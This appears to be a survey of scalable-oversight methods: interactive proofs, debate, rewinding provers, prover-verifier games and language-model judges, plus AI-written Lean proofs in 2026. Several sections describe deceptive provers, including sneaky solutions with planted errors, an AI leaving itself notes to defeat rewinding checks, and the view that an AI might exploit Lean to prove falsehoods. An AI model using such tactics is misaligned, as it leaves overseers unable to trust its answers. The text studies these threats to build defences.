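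This is a debate before a machine judge, and it works for programs that nobody wants to run on Ethereum itself. But unlike a proof checker, the judge lets a false result stand if nobody challenges it in time. Arbitrum's designers expected disputes to be rare because the loser forfeits a deposit, so the system can run for a long time without testing its challengers.

Even here, a single prover can sometimes be enough. Chen and colleagues point to SNARKs, short cryptographic proofs that let a verifier check a long computation quickly and are already widely used. SNARKs are secure only against provers with limited computing power, and making one usually takes far more work than running the computation. An opponent therefore mainly saves the provers work, because they don't have to prove anything unless someone lies.

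### Models that prove their own answers

After the collapse, the game has one prover and a fixed verifier. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studied how to train a model as the prover. The model had to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers up to 10,000 and prove that its answer was right.

The greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. The proof consists of two numbers, −3 and 7, because −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. The verifier, a short hand-written program, checks this equation and checks that 21 divides both inputs. These checks are enough because any number that divides both inputs also divides −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462, which is 21, so no common divisor can be larger. The verifier therefore rejects every wrong answer, whatever proof the prover supplies.

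Soundness is therefore perfect, and what training has to improve is completeness. Amit and colleagues call the share of inputs on which the verifier accepts a model's answer and proof its verifiability. If that share is β, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model must be right on at least β − s of the inputs. In the GCD task s is zero. They trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters in several ways:

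| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reward for each accepted proof | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also show intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, which produces the two numbers in the proof. Models that saw only the first few steps in training could still prove some answers that require more steps, so they weren't just copying the procedure. Training by reward took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for training on examples.

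The 60.3% row shows a drawback of demanding proofs. That model gave the right answer 98.8% of the time, so for more than a third of the inputs it was right but couldn't prove it. A user who accepts only proved answers would discard these, but would know which answers to trust. An average accuracy of 99.8% doesn't show which individual answers are correct. The method also needs a verifier for each task, and Amit and colleagues trained a separate model for each one.

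### Lean certificates in 2026

For most of the history of proof checkers, the hard part was producing the formal proof. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, at 13 million lines. Checking now depends on having enough hardware. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile the Fermat proof and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

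The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 closely followed the one-prover pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had asked whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. They showed that it cannot if, whenever a certain kind of polynomial varies enough, some single variable has a substantial influence on its value. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and that Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too.

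No second AI system had to argue against the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, but people did read it. Guy Blanc and three colleagues, who had settled a special case that August, went through the proof, sent comments and wrote an exposition for other experts. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the Lean version. When writing *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had understood it. In 2019, Aaronson had blogged about an earlier attempt to prove the conjecture, which turned out to be wrong.

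Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the claimed proof came as Lean code with a four-page note and no paper, so experts had almost nothing to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore focused on what Lean's kernel doesn't settle. They put a definition of the hypothesis that specialists had already vetted in a separate file, and used two independent tools to confirm that the code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. The checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

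*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the checks, which Sutherland ran with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. One independent checker accepted it in just under 28 minutes, and the checker con-leche accepted it in a little over three, each on dozens of processor threads. Some runs failed, but none of the failures counted against the theorem. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Another checker hit its step limit on five of the 175,187 modules, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

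The record so far supports trusting such certificates. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. By mid-November, three had been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena, and none of the three had Lean code. However, a certificate covers only the statement in the code, and in about 38 cases that wasn't the paper's main theorem. As of 20 November, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, knew of no AI result with a Lean certificate that had needed to be retracted. He still thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses in Lean to prove a false statement. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unless asked to.

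Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and they can't learn that from a kernel's verdict. OpenAI's October release included a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. Dana Moshkovitz is a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture. Her first impression was that much of OpenAI's proof was unclear, and she compared it to the writing of someone on psychedelics (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

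## Can a machine check claims that depend on human judgement or other black boxes?

A proof checker needs the whole claim in a formal language, but many claims people want checked depend on something nobody can write out that way. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. The right answers depend on legal judgement, which nobody has written as a program that a machine judge could run. Other claims depend on what is on the web or the outcome of a laboratory test.

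Theorists model human judgement, or any other black box, as an oracle, a function O that takes a question and returns one bit. The machine judge and the provers can all put questions to O, but none of them can look inside it. An oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, though a person might not. The task becomes a program that sometimes calls O. For example, the program might split a contract into clauses, ask a lawyer about each one and combine the replies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that in analyses of this kind, human judgements define what is correct, while an algorithm does the verifying.

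A proof system relativises if its completeness, soundness and efficiency hold for every possible oracle, or black box, that all parties can query. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. That rule makes sense when a person's judgement decides whether a claim is true, but it is too strict for claims that involve no black box, such as a claim about the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

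### Where a second prover makes a difference

Debate's theorem relativises, meaning that it still holds if the judge's program H can consult an oracle. This is because the proof doesn't depend on how H works internally.

IP = PSPACE, the corresponding theorem for one prover and a judge who tosses coins, does not relativise. In the worked example, the judge finished by putting the random numbers 10, 7 and 5 into the polynomial x(y + z − yz). Suppose the formula had been "x and O(y, z)", where O is a lawyer's opinion on a case described by two yes-or-no facts. The judge would need the value of O at y = 7 and z = 5, but the lawyer can only judge cases in which each fact is true or false. With two facts, the judge could ask about all four cases and work out the polynomial that fits the answers, but 100 facts would give 2^100 cases, which is too many to ask about.

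The theorem for two opposing provers still holds when a claim depends on a black box, but the theorem for one prover fails. The second prover's theoretical advantage therefore matters most for claims that depend on a person, a database or an experiment.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes debates in which the number of questions to people stays constant no matter how long the computation is. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is sound only if a lawyer would approve every one. Alice claims that it is sound. Bob names a clause that he thinks the lawyer would reject, and the judge asks the lawyer about only that clause.

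Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove that no single-prover method can achieve such savings for every computation. The "ROM" in the title is the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random but fixed. For any running time t, there are computations of about t steps that a judge can't verify unless its number of oracle questions grows as fast as t. The reason is that the output may depend on every single answer. In terms of the contract, the argument goes like this:

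1. The lawyer would reject clause 6,214 and approve the other 9,999, so Alice's claim is false.
2. Alice imagines a second lawyer who approves clause 6,214 too, and otherwise agrees with the real one. If this lawyer were the oracle, her claim would be true.
3. Alice sends exactly the messages that an honest prover would send if the imagined lawyer were the oracle. By completeness, a judge who consulted the imagined lawyer would accept them.
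4. The judge consults the real lawyer about 100 clauses. Unless clause 6,214 is among them, the judge hears the same answers that the imagined lawyer would have given, and accepts.

If nothing distinguishes the bad clause from the others, the judge misses it 99% of the time. More rounds of conversation don't help. Neither does cryptography, because Alice does no more work than an honest prover, so limiting her computing power doesn't stop her. The theorem doesn't rule out methods suited to particular oracles. In a random oracle no clause looks more suspicious than another, but a lawyer's verdicts follow patterns that a judge might exploit.

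### When a few spot checks are enough

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. One false answer can change later questions, so an answer counts as wrong only if it differs from O's answer to the question actually asked.

For a robust computation, one prover is enough:

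1. Alice records an answer to every question that the computation puts to the oracle.
2. Once these answers are filled in, the computation contains no black box. Alice can therefore use the usual methods to prove that the recorded answers lead to the output she claims.
3. The judge picks a few recorded answers at random and puts the same questions to O.

Suppose the computation asks 100,000 questions and still gives the right output when up to 5% of the answers are wrong. If Alice's output is false but follows from her record, more than 5,000 of the recorded answers must be false. Each random check therefore has less than a 95% chance of missing them. The chance that 36 checks all miss is less than 0.95^36, or about 16%, and with 270 checks it falls below one in a million. These figures would be the same if the computation asked a billion questions.

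The probability that t checks all miss is at most (1 − ε)^t, which is at most e^(−εt), so the number of checks needed is proportional to 1/ε. Guan and colleagues use (ln 6)/ε checks, rounded up, to keep the chance that all of them miss to at most one in six.

| Robustness ε | Checks for a miss of at most 1 in 6 | Checks for a miss of at most 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 39 |
| 5% | 36 | 270 |
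| 1% | 180 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 1,792 | 13,809 |

The method works only if Alice can't change her record after she learns which answers the judge will check. In the version by Chen and colleagues that takes the least computation, Alice first sends a hash of the whole record, as in the blockchain disputes. That version is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Their other versions are secure against any prover, but the judge's work increases with the size and depth of the computation.

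Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes could overturn wouldn't mean much. They suggest that designers could make many tasks robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

That is plausible for an overall rating, but it doesn't work for contracts, the opening example in their paper. Suppose five lawyers judge each of the 10,000 clauses and the majority decides. Alice can then get a bad clause through by falsifying three of the 50,000 answers. To have a 5 in 6 chance of finding at least one of the three, the judge would have to check about 22,500 answers. It would be quicker to ask one lawyer about every clause. Using five lawyers protects each clause against one lawyer's mistake, but the whole contract still depends on every clause.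 Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

### Oracles with algebraic structure

Their other protocol places no condition on the computation but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. The judge then needs to query the oracle only once.

Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 101, the oracle squares its input, and the computation queries it on 2, 5 and 8. Alice encodes the questions as a polynomial G(z) = 3z − 1, which takes these values at z = 1, 2 and 3. The true answers are 4, 25 and 64, and the polynomial (3z − 1)² encodes them in the same way. If Alice falsely claims that the second answer is 26, she must use F(z) = 8z² − 2z − 2, the only polynomial of degree at most two that gives 4, 26 and 64 at those points. The judge picks a random point, say z = 50. There G is 48 and F is 1, but the oracle's answer for 48 is 82, so Alice loses. Her polynomial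 agrees with the true one at only 2 of the 101 points. In the full protocol, cryptographic commitments keep her from changing either polynomial after she learns the judge's point.

One false answer therefore affects nearly every point the judge might check. But the oracle must also answer questions the computation never asked, such as the one about 48. A person can't answer a question that lies algebraically between two real ones. A database can if someone first extends it into a polynomial, but each value of the polynomial generally depends on the whole database, so the judge would have to rely on whoever maintains it. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

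### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues found a way to hold Alice to her record without a hash and without making the judge read all of it. In their method, the judge controls the computer that runs the AI model, so it can save the model's state and restore it later, which judges in the classical theory can't do.

In a rewindable interactive proof, Alice computes her record, together with the value of every gate in the circuit, and encodes it with an error-correcting code. Any difference between two records appears in many positions of their encodings, so the judge can check the whole record by reading a few positions. Alice doesn't send the encoded record. Instead, the judge saves her state and asks for one symbol, then restores the saved state and asks for another. Each time, Alice knows only the current question and what she knew when her state was saved.

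Her answer to one question therefore can't depend on the others, and her possible replies from the saved state amount to one fixed record. If the record contains the oracle's true answers, it doesn't lead to the false output, and her proof fails. If it does lead to the false output, more than a fraction ε of its answers are false, and spot checks will probably find one. Rewinding her works much like questioning suspects separately, and Guan and colleagues prove that rewindable proofs are exactly as powerful as proofs with several provers who can't communicate.

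The judge must ask the oracle a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, and after reading the circuit once, it can check many runs with little further work. An honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation. The guarantee holds without an honest opponent and against provers with unlimited computing power. The method also uses no cryptography, which Guan and colleagues think is an advantage now that AI is bringing cryptographic assumptions under closer scrutiny.

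The check works only if the restored model does not remember the other questions. Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if a cheating prover has access to storage that the rewind does not reset. An AI agent that can write to a file, post to a website or send a message to another running model could leave itself a note before the judge restores it. The judge would have to cut off all such channels during the check, although agents often need them to be useful.

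### The experiment

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an oracle taken from the first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues. The oracle uses a small classifier that predicts a handwritten digit from six pixels. On random sets of six pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. Given six pixels and a candidate digit, the oracle returns yes if the classifier predicts that digit. Each circuit queries the oracle on many random six-pixel sets from one image and accepts the digit if more than half of the answers are yes. The researchers ran circuits with between 2^8 and 2^26 oracle gates on 50 images, and set the chance of accepting a false output at about one in a trillion.

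| Oracle gates | Judge's oracle queries (median) | Direct evaluation | Judge's time, relative to direct evaluation | Prover's time, relative to direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 (256) | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 2^20 (about 1 million) | 76 | 238 µs | 3.97× | 64.8× |
| 2^22 (about 4 million) | 76 | 953 µs | 1.17× | 60.9× |
| 2^24 (about 17 million) | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39× | 59.2× |
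| 2^26 (about 67 million) | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12× | 58.8× |

The judge's median number of queries stayed close to 76 at every size because the circuits' robustness stayed close to 31%. For circuits of about seven million gates or more, checking took the judge less time than evaluating the circuit. This comparison understates the protocol's benefit, because the researchers had stored all the classifier's answers in a table, where a lookup takes a fraction of a nanosecond. If each answer came from a large model or a person, the number of queries would affect the judge's total time far more than the rest of its work, and checking would save time on much smaller circuits.

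The experiment shows that the protocol runs and how much work it takes, but not that it is needed for this task. Guan and colleagues point out that the judge could estimate a majority without a prover by sampling about as many sets of pixels itself. A prover becomes useful when the circuit processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, which these circuits did not do. The researchers also picked images for which the smallest circuit was at least 12.5% robust. The prover was an ordinary program, so nobody has yet saved and restored a large language model in this way, and the protocol doesn't count the work of each restoration.

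A second experiment measured how much proving time rewinding saves compared with cryptography. It used rewinding in place of the cryptographic commitments in Flock, an existing system for proving that a batch of hashes is correct. The prover ran about twice as fast, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 on the largest batch.

### The person behind the judge

In all these protocols, a program reads the proof and gives the verdict, and a person answers perhaps 80 short questions where direct evaluation would have needed millions. People still set the standard, though. If the lawyer tends to approve a certain kind of harmful clause, the machine judge will certify contracts that contain it. Robustness protects against scattered mistakes but not against a mistake that the same person, or a whole panel, makes every time.

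Ordinary inconsistency causes a different problem, because the judge in the protocol by Guan and colleagues rejects as soon as one checked answer differs from the recorded one. If a person's reply differs from an honest prover's record 1% of the time, all 76 checks will match in only 47% of cases, so the judge will reject more than half of true claims. A version for real people would have to tolerate some mismatches and use more checks to compensate.

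The theory also lets an honest prover question the oracle any number of times. In practice, no person will answer 67 million questions to fill in a record, so an AI prover would need a model of human judgement to predict the answers.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes using real answers instead. The oracle returns each answer with a digital signature, which anyone can verify without asking the oracle again. For example, an occupational physician could sign each judgement about an employee's medical records. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so a single prover can prove any claim of this kind, robust or not. The judge has to trust the physician to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key private. This saves the judge work, but the physician still has to answer every question that arises in the computation.

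Signatures can also keep the records confidential. Chiesa and colleagues prove that without signatures, neither a single prover nor a debate can keep records confidential in general. In one of their examples, a company wants to prove that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. To check a result, the judge would have to submit the molecule to the laboratory, and would learn its structure. If the laboratory signs its results, the company can prove to the judge that it has a molecule that passed, without revealing the molecule.

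People must also define the computation by deciding which questions to put to the lawyer or the physician and how to combine the answers into a verdict. Chen and colleagues assume that the judge has a description of the computation but is too weak to carry it out. They leave open what a judge could do about a task that nobody knows how to describe.

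## Can a small trained model serve as the judge?

A learned verifier can judge a task that nobody knows how to write down as a computation, because it learns from examples of right and wrong answers. But it has no proof of soundness, so its designers have to test how hard it is to fool.

### A judge that sees six pixels

The six-pixel digit classifier in the rewinding experiment comes from a 2018 debate experiment by Irving and colleagues, where it was the judge. They trained it on random pixels from the strokes of handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset.

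The researchers then froze the judge and let two debaters see the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one. The debaters took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six, and the one whose digit the judge scored higher won. The researchers ran the debate with all nine possible false digits for each image and counted the image as a win for the honest debater only if it beat every one. By this strict count, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images.

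| Pixels | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit in advance | Debate, liar may switch digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

In the last column, the liar doesn't have to commit to a digit in advance. It can wait to see which wrong digit the revealed pixels support, and it wins if the judge gives any wrong verdict. With four pixels, this removes most of the benefit of debate.

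The lies that still succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, such as claiming that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest debater therefore couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

The experiment shows that a fixed, weak judge can reach good verdicts when honest and dishonest debaters compete to inform it. But the debaters' evidence was pixels, which can't be false the way sentences can. The debaters were also a search program that could test thousands of continuations on the judge before each move, so the result is weak evidence of what trained debaters would do.

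Irving and colleagues deliberately kept the judge fixed, because training it alongside the debaters would require the true answer during the game, and debate is supposed to work without that answer. Prover–verifier training does require known answers, and uses them to teach the verifier what to accept.

### Why the verifier should commit first

In the game Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, the verifier's loss is −log p(correct answer), where p is the probability the verifier assigns. The prover's loss is −log p("yes"). The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no". Whether the game produces a sound verifier depends on which player must choose its strategy first, and on when the players receive the question.

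In their simplest task, the prover sees a bit, and the verifier has to guess it from the prover's message. The prover's goal is to get the verifier to guess 1. It may send "1" only if the bit is 1 and "0" only if the bit is 0, but it may always send a blank. Ideally, the prover sends "1" whenever it can, and the verifier guesses 1 only when it receives "1".

- If the verifier commits first, it can commit to accepting only "1". The prover then does best by sending "1" whenever the bit is 1.
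- If the prover commits first, it does best by always sending a blank. The verifier can only assign each bit a probability of 1/2, which costs the prover log 2, or about 0.69. If the prover's messages gave the bit away and the verifier became 99% sure each time, the prover's average loss would be about 2.3, because being caught is so expensive. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone".
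- If both commit at once, the ideal arrangement is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. But it is also an equilibrium for the verifier to ignore all messages and the prover to send useless ones.
- If the verifier sees the question before it chooses a strategy, it can simply adopt the strategy of always giving that question's answer. It then never learns to check anything.

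Anil and colleagues compared eight possible orders in which the verifier and prover commit and the question is revealed. Every equilibrium gives a complete and sound protocol only when the verifier commits before the prover does and before seeing the question.

Training in that order takes a lot of computation, because each verifier update has to account for how the prover will respond. The researchers instead updated the two networks in turn, which corresponds to both committing at the same time, and then tested whether the verifier was sound. High accuracy during training would not have been enough to show this, because the verifier might have learned to recognise some habit of its prover. So they froze the verifier and, in one test, kept training the prover. In another, they adjusted the numbers in the message directly to make acceptance as likely as possible.

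The measure was precision, the share of the verifier's "yes" answers that are correct. On the bit-guessing task, precision stayed at 100%. On the task of finding a plus sign in a 10 × 10 image, it stayed at 100% against the retrained prover and fell only to 99% against optimised messages. Verifiers that had trained only with cooperative provers scored 0% on every test because they had learned to accept whatever they received. A learned verifier therefore needs to train against dishonest provers. Even then, as Anil and colleagues point out, there may be false proofs that would fool it but that the search didn't find.

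### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family both as the helpful and sneaky provers and as the verifiers of grade-school mathematics, with computed labels. Half of the training problems went to the prover and half to the verifier, so the two never trained on the same problem. The verifier moved first in each round, as the theory recommends:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
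2. The prover also starts from its original weights. It learns by reinforcement learning to play both the helpful and the sneaky role, depending on its instructions.
3. In the main runs, the round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new solutions then join the verifier's examples for the next round.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for that problem and role. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, and the verifier scores them 3, 1, 0 and −2. The average is 0.5.

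| Score | Score minus average | Reward if correct | Reward if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

For the sneaky prover, the last two columns are swapped. Oddly, the rule gives −1 to a correct solution with a low score from the verifier, which is less than it gives to a wrong solution with a score just above average.

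Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, and it worked worse. They think the helpful and sneaky roles quickly developed different writing styles under it, so the verifier could learn to recognise the author instead of checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions throughout that training. Under the reward in the table, the classifier could do so by the end of the first round, but by the final round did little better than chance.

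Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier, and its mistakes became harder to spot. In a late example, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution's only error is to divide 1,150 by 400 and get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons when three would be enough.

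### How small the verifier can be

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size, which they measured by the computing power that went into its pretraining.

| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | Result of training |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable; weak provers with hard-to-read solutions |
| One thousandth to about one sixtieth | Stable; provers became more accurate and verifiers more robust |
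| Equal | Strong provers with hard-to-read solutions; no gain in the verifier's robustness over the rounds |

With the smallest verifier, the prover answered a question about the age of a girl's father by adding sums of money and concluding that he had paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this verifier was too weak to check anything. They suggest that when the verifier was as large as the prover, the sneaky prover could too easily simulate the verifier's mistakes. They couldn't rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases.

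Within the stable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with newly trained provers that played only the sneaky role, using three rewards. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth round. The researchers acknowledge that these tests cover only a few kinds of attack.

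### Solutions that people can check

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover solely to get the right final answer, without a verifier. It became good at solving the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct.

To measure the effect on readers, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. The longer the baseline had trained, the more slowly and less accurately the contractors judged its solutions. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately with each round of training, although its training did not reward clarity to people. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, and far more of them were correct.

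The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution. They became worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds, as one would expect if flaws that fool a small model also fool people. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" because learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Of the two, only fatigue could explain the decline, since practice should have made the contractors better.

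### The accuracy cost of legibility

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the baseline trained only for correctness, about 60% against 80% according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call such a loss a legibility tax. They suspected it arose because the model had to use the same text to solve the problem and to explain the solution, and suggested using a different model for each.

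Kim and Lee used a small trained verifier as the judge. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then froze it. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's working so that the verifier can check it. This translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, in which case a sound verifier should reject the result. A sneaky translator sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

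Kim and Lee used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters as solver and translator, and a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters as verifier. They tested each system on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver after training | 57.0% |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the 2024 game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. But the 22.3% is a poor measure of the legibility tax, because Kim and Lee rebuilt the 2024 game with different models, a different training algorithm and a sneaky prover that knew the correct answer. Training also stopped in the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Kim and Lee add that their prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may have been another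 main cause of the loss. The translator could draw on the solver's working.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their samples gives reason for doubt. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126 and then gives the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator goes through the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. The text had become shorter, as Kim and Lee observe, but it had lost the one step that separates the right answer from the wrong one, so a reader who wants to check the answer has to supply that step.

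### Letting the verifier ask questions

In all these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier gives a verdict. Hammond and Adam-Day studied verifiers that can reply. They also showed that the guarantee by Anil and colleagues depends on restrictions on the players' strategies. If those restrictions are relaxed, the link between equilibria and sound protocols no longer holds.

An alternative, the neural interactive proof, lets the verifier and prover exchange many messages, and they are evaluated on their worst-case performance. The usual training goal, a low average error, doesn't guarantee soundness. A verifier that is right about 99% of programs might still accept one particular faulty program every time, and a dishonest prover could always submit that program.

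Hammond and Adam-Day first tested whether verifiers could tell if two small networks of about ten nodes had the same structure. The verifiers became almost perfect when they could exchange questions and answers with a prover, but did no better than before with a single message or a debate. The researchers attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple method in which the verifier picks a random node in one network and asks the prover for its counterpart in the other.

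The harder test was to decide whether a Python program met a description in plain English. Half of the programs contained a bug that a language model had inserted, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o served as the provers and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifiers, and both were trained over eight rounds on exchanges in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. Accuracy improved most, by about 11%, when the verifier questioned one prover or two separate provers. Questioning two also left the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

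Part of that gain reflects a weak baseline. The lone verifier initially rejected too many programs, and training it only on its correct verdicts reinforced this bias. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels during training, its accuracy rose considerably, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little. The same correction improved the worst-case performance of every protocol, especially debate.

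### Language models as judges

All the prover–verifier games above need known answers to train the verifier. Without known answers, a developer can ask an existing language model to judge. Several experiments test whether a debate between stronger models helps such a judge.

By 2024 the results were mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but it helped less when the judge could see everything. Zachary Kenton led a large comparison at Google DeepMind that year. According to Hammond and Adam-Day's summary, the study found that debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, but was only slightly better than letting the judge decide alone. The debaters in that study had not been trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) added this training and found that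 it made judges more accurate after debates, but not after consultancy.

Judges have become much stronger since then. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems with known answers. The stronger model proposed a solution, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged. The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how many points debate added over consultancy.

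| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

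The gains came mainly from rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge summarised the critic's objection rather than testing it, doing less checking of its own than it did without a critic. Further rounds of argument made no difference in any pair, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit with less computation.

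Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In an update that adds mathematics, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes the dividing line as a capability threshold that the judge has to reach. The number of problems the judge can solve alone doesn't show where this threshold lies. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one logic problem in eight and still became a much better judge with a critic's help.

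On questions of fact, model judges have done less well. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models had less room to improve than the people, about half of whom started with a false belief by design. But when false starting beliefs were simulated in the models, debate still brought no comparable gain in most settings. Panels of up to seven model judges were no more accurate as a group after a debate.

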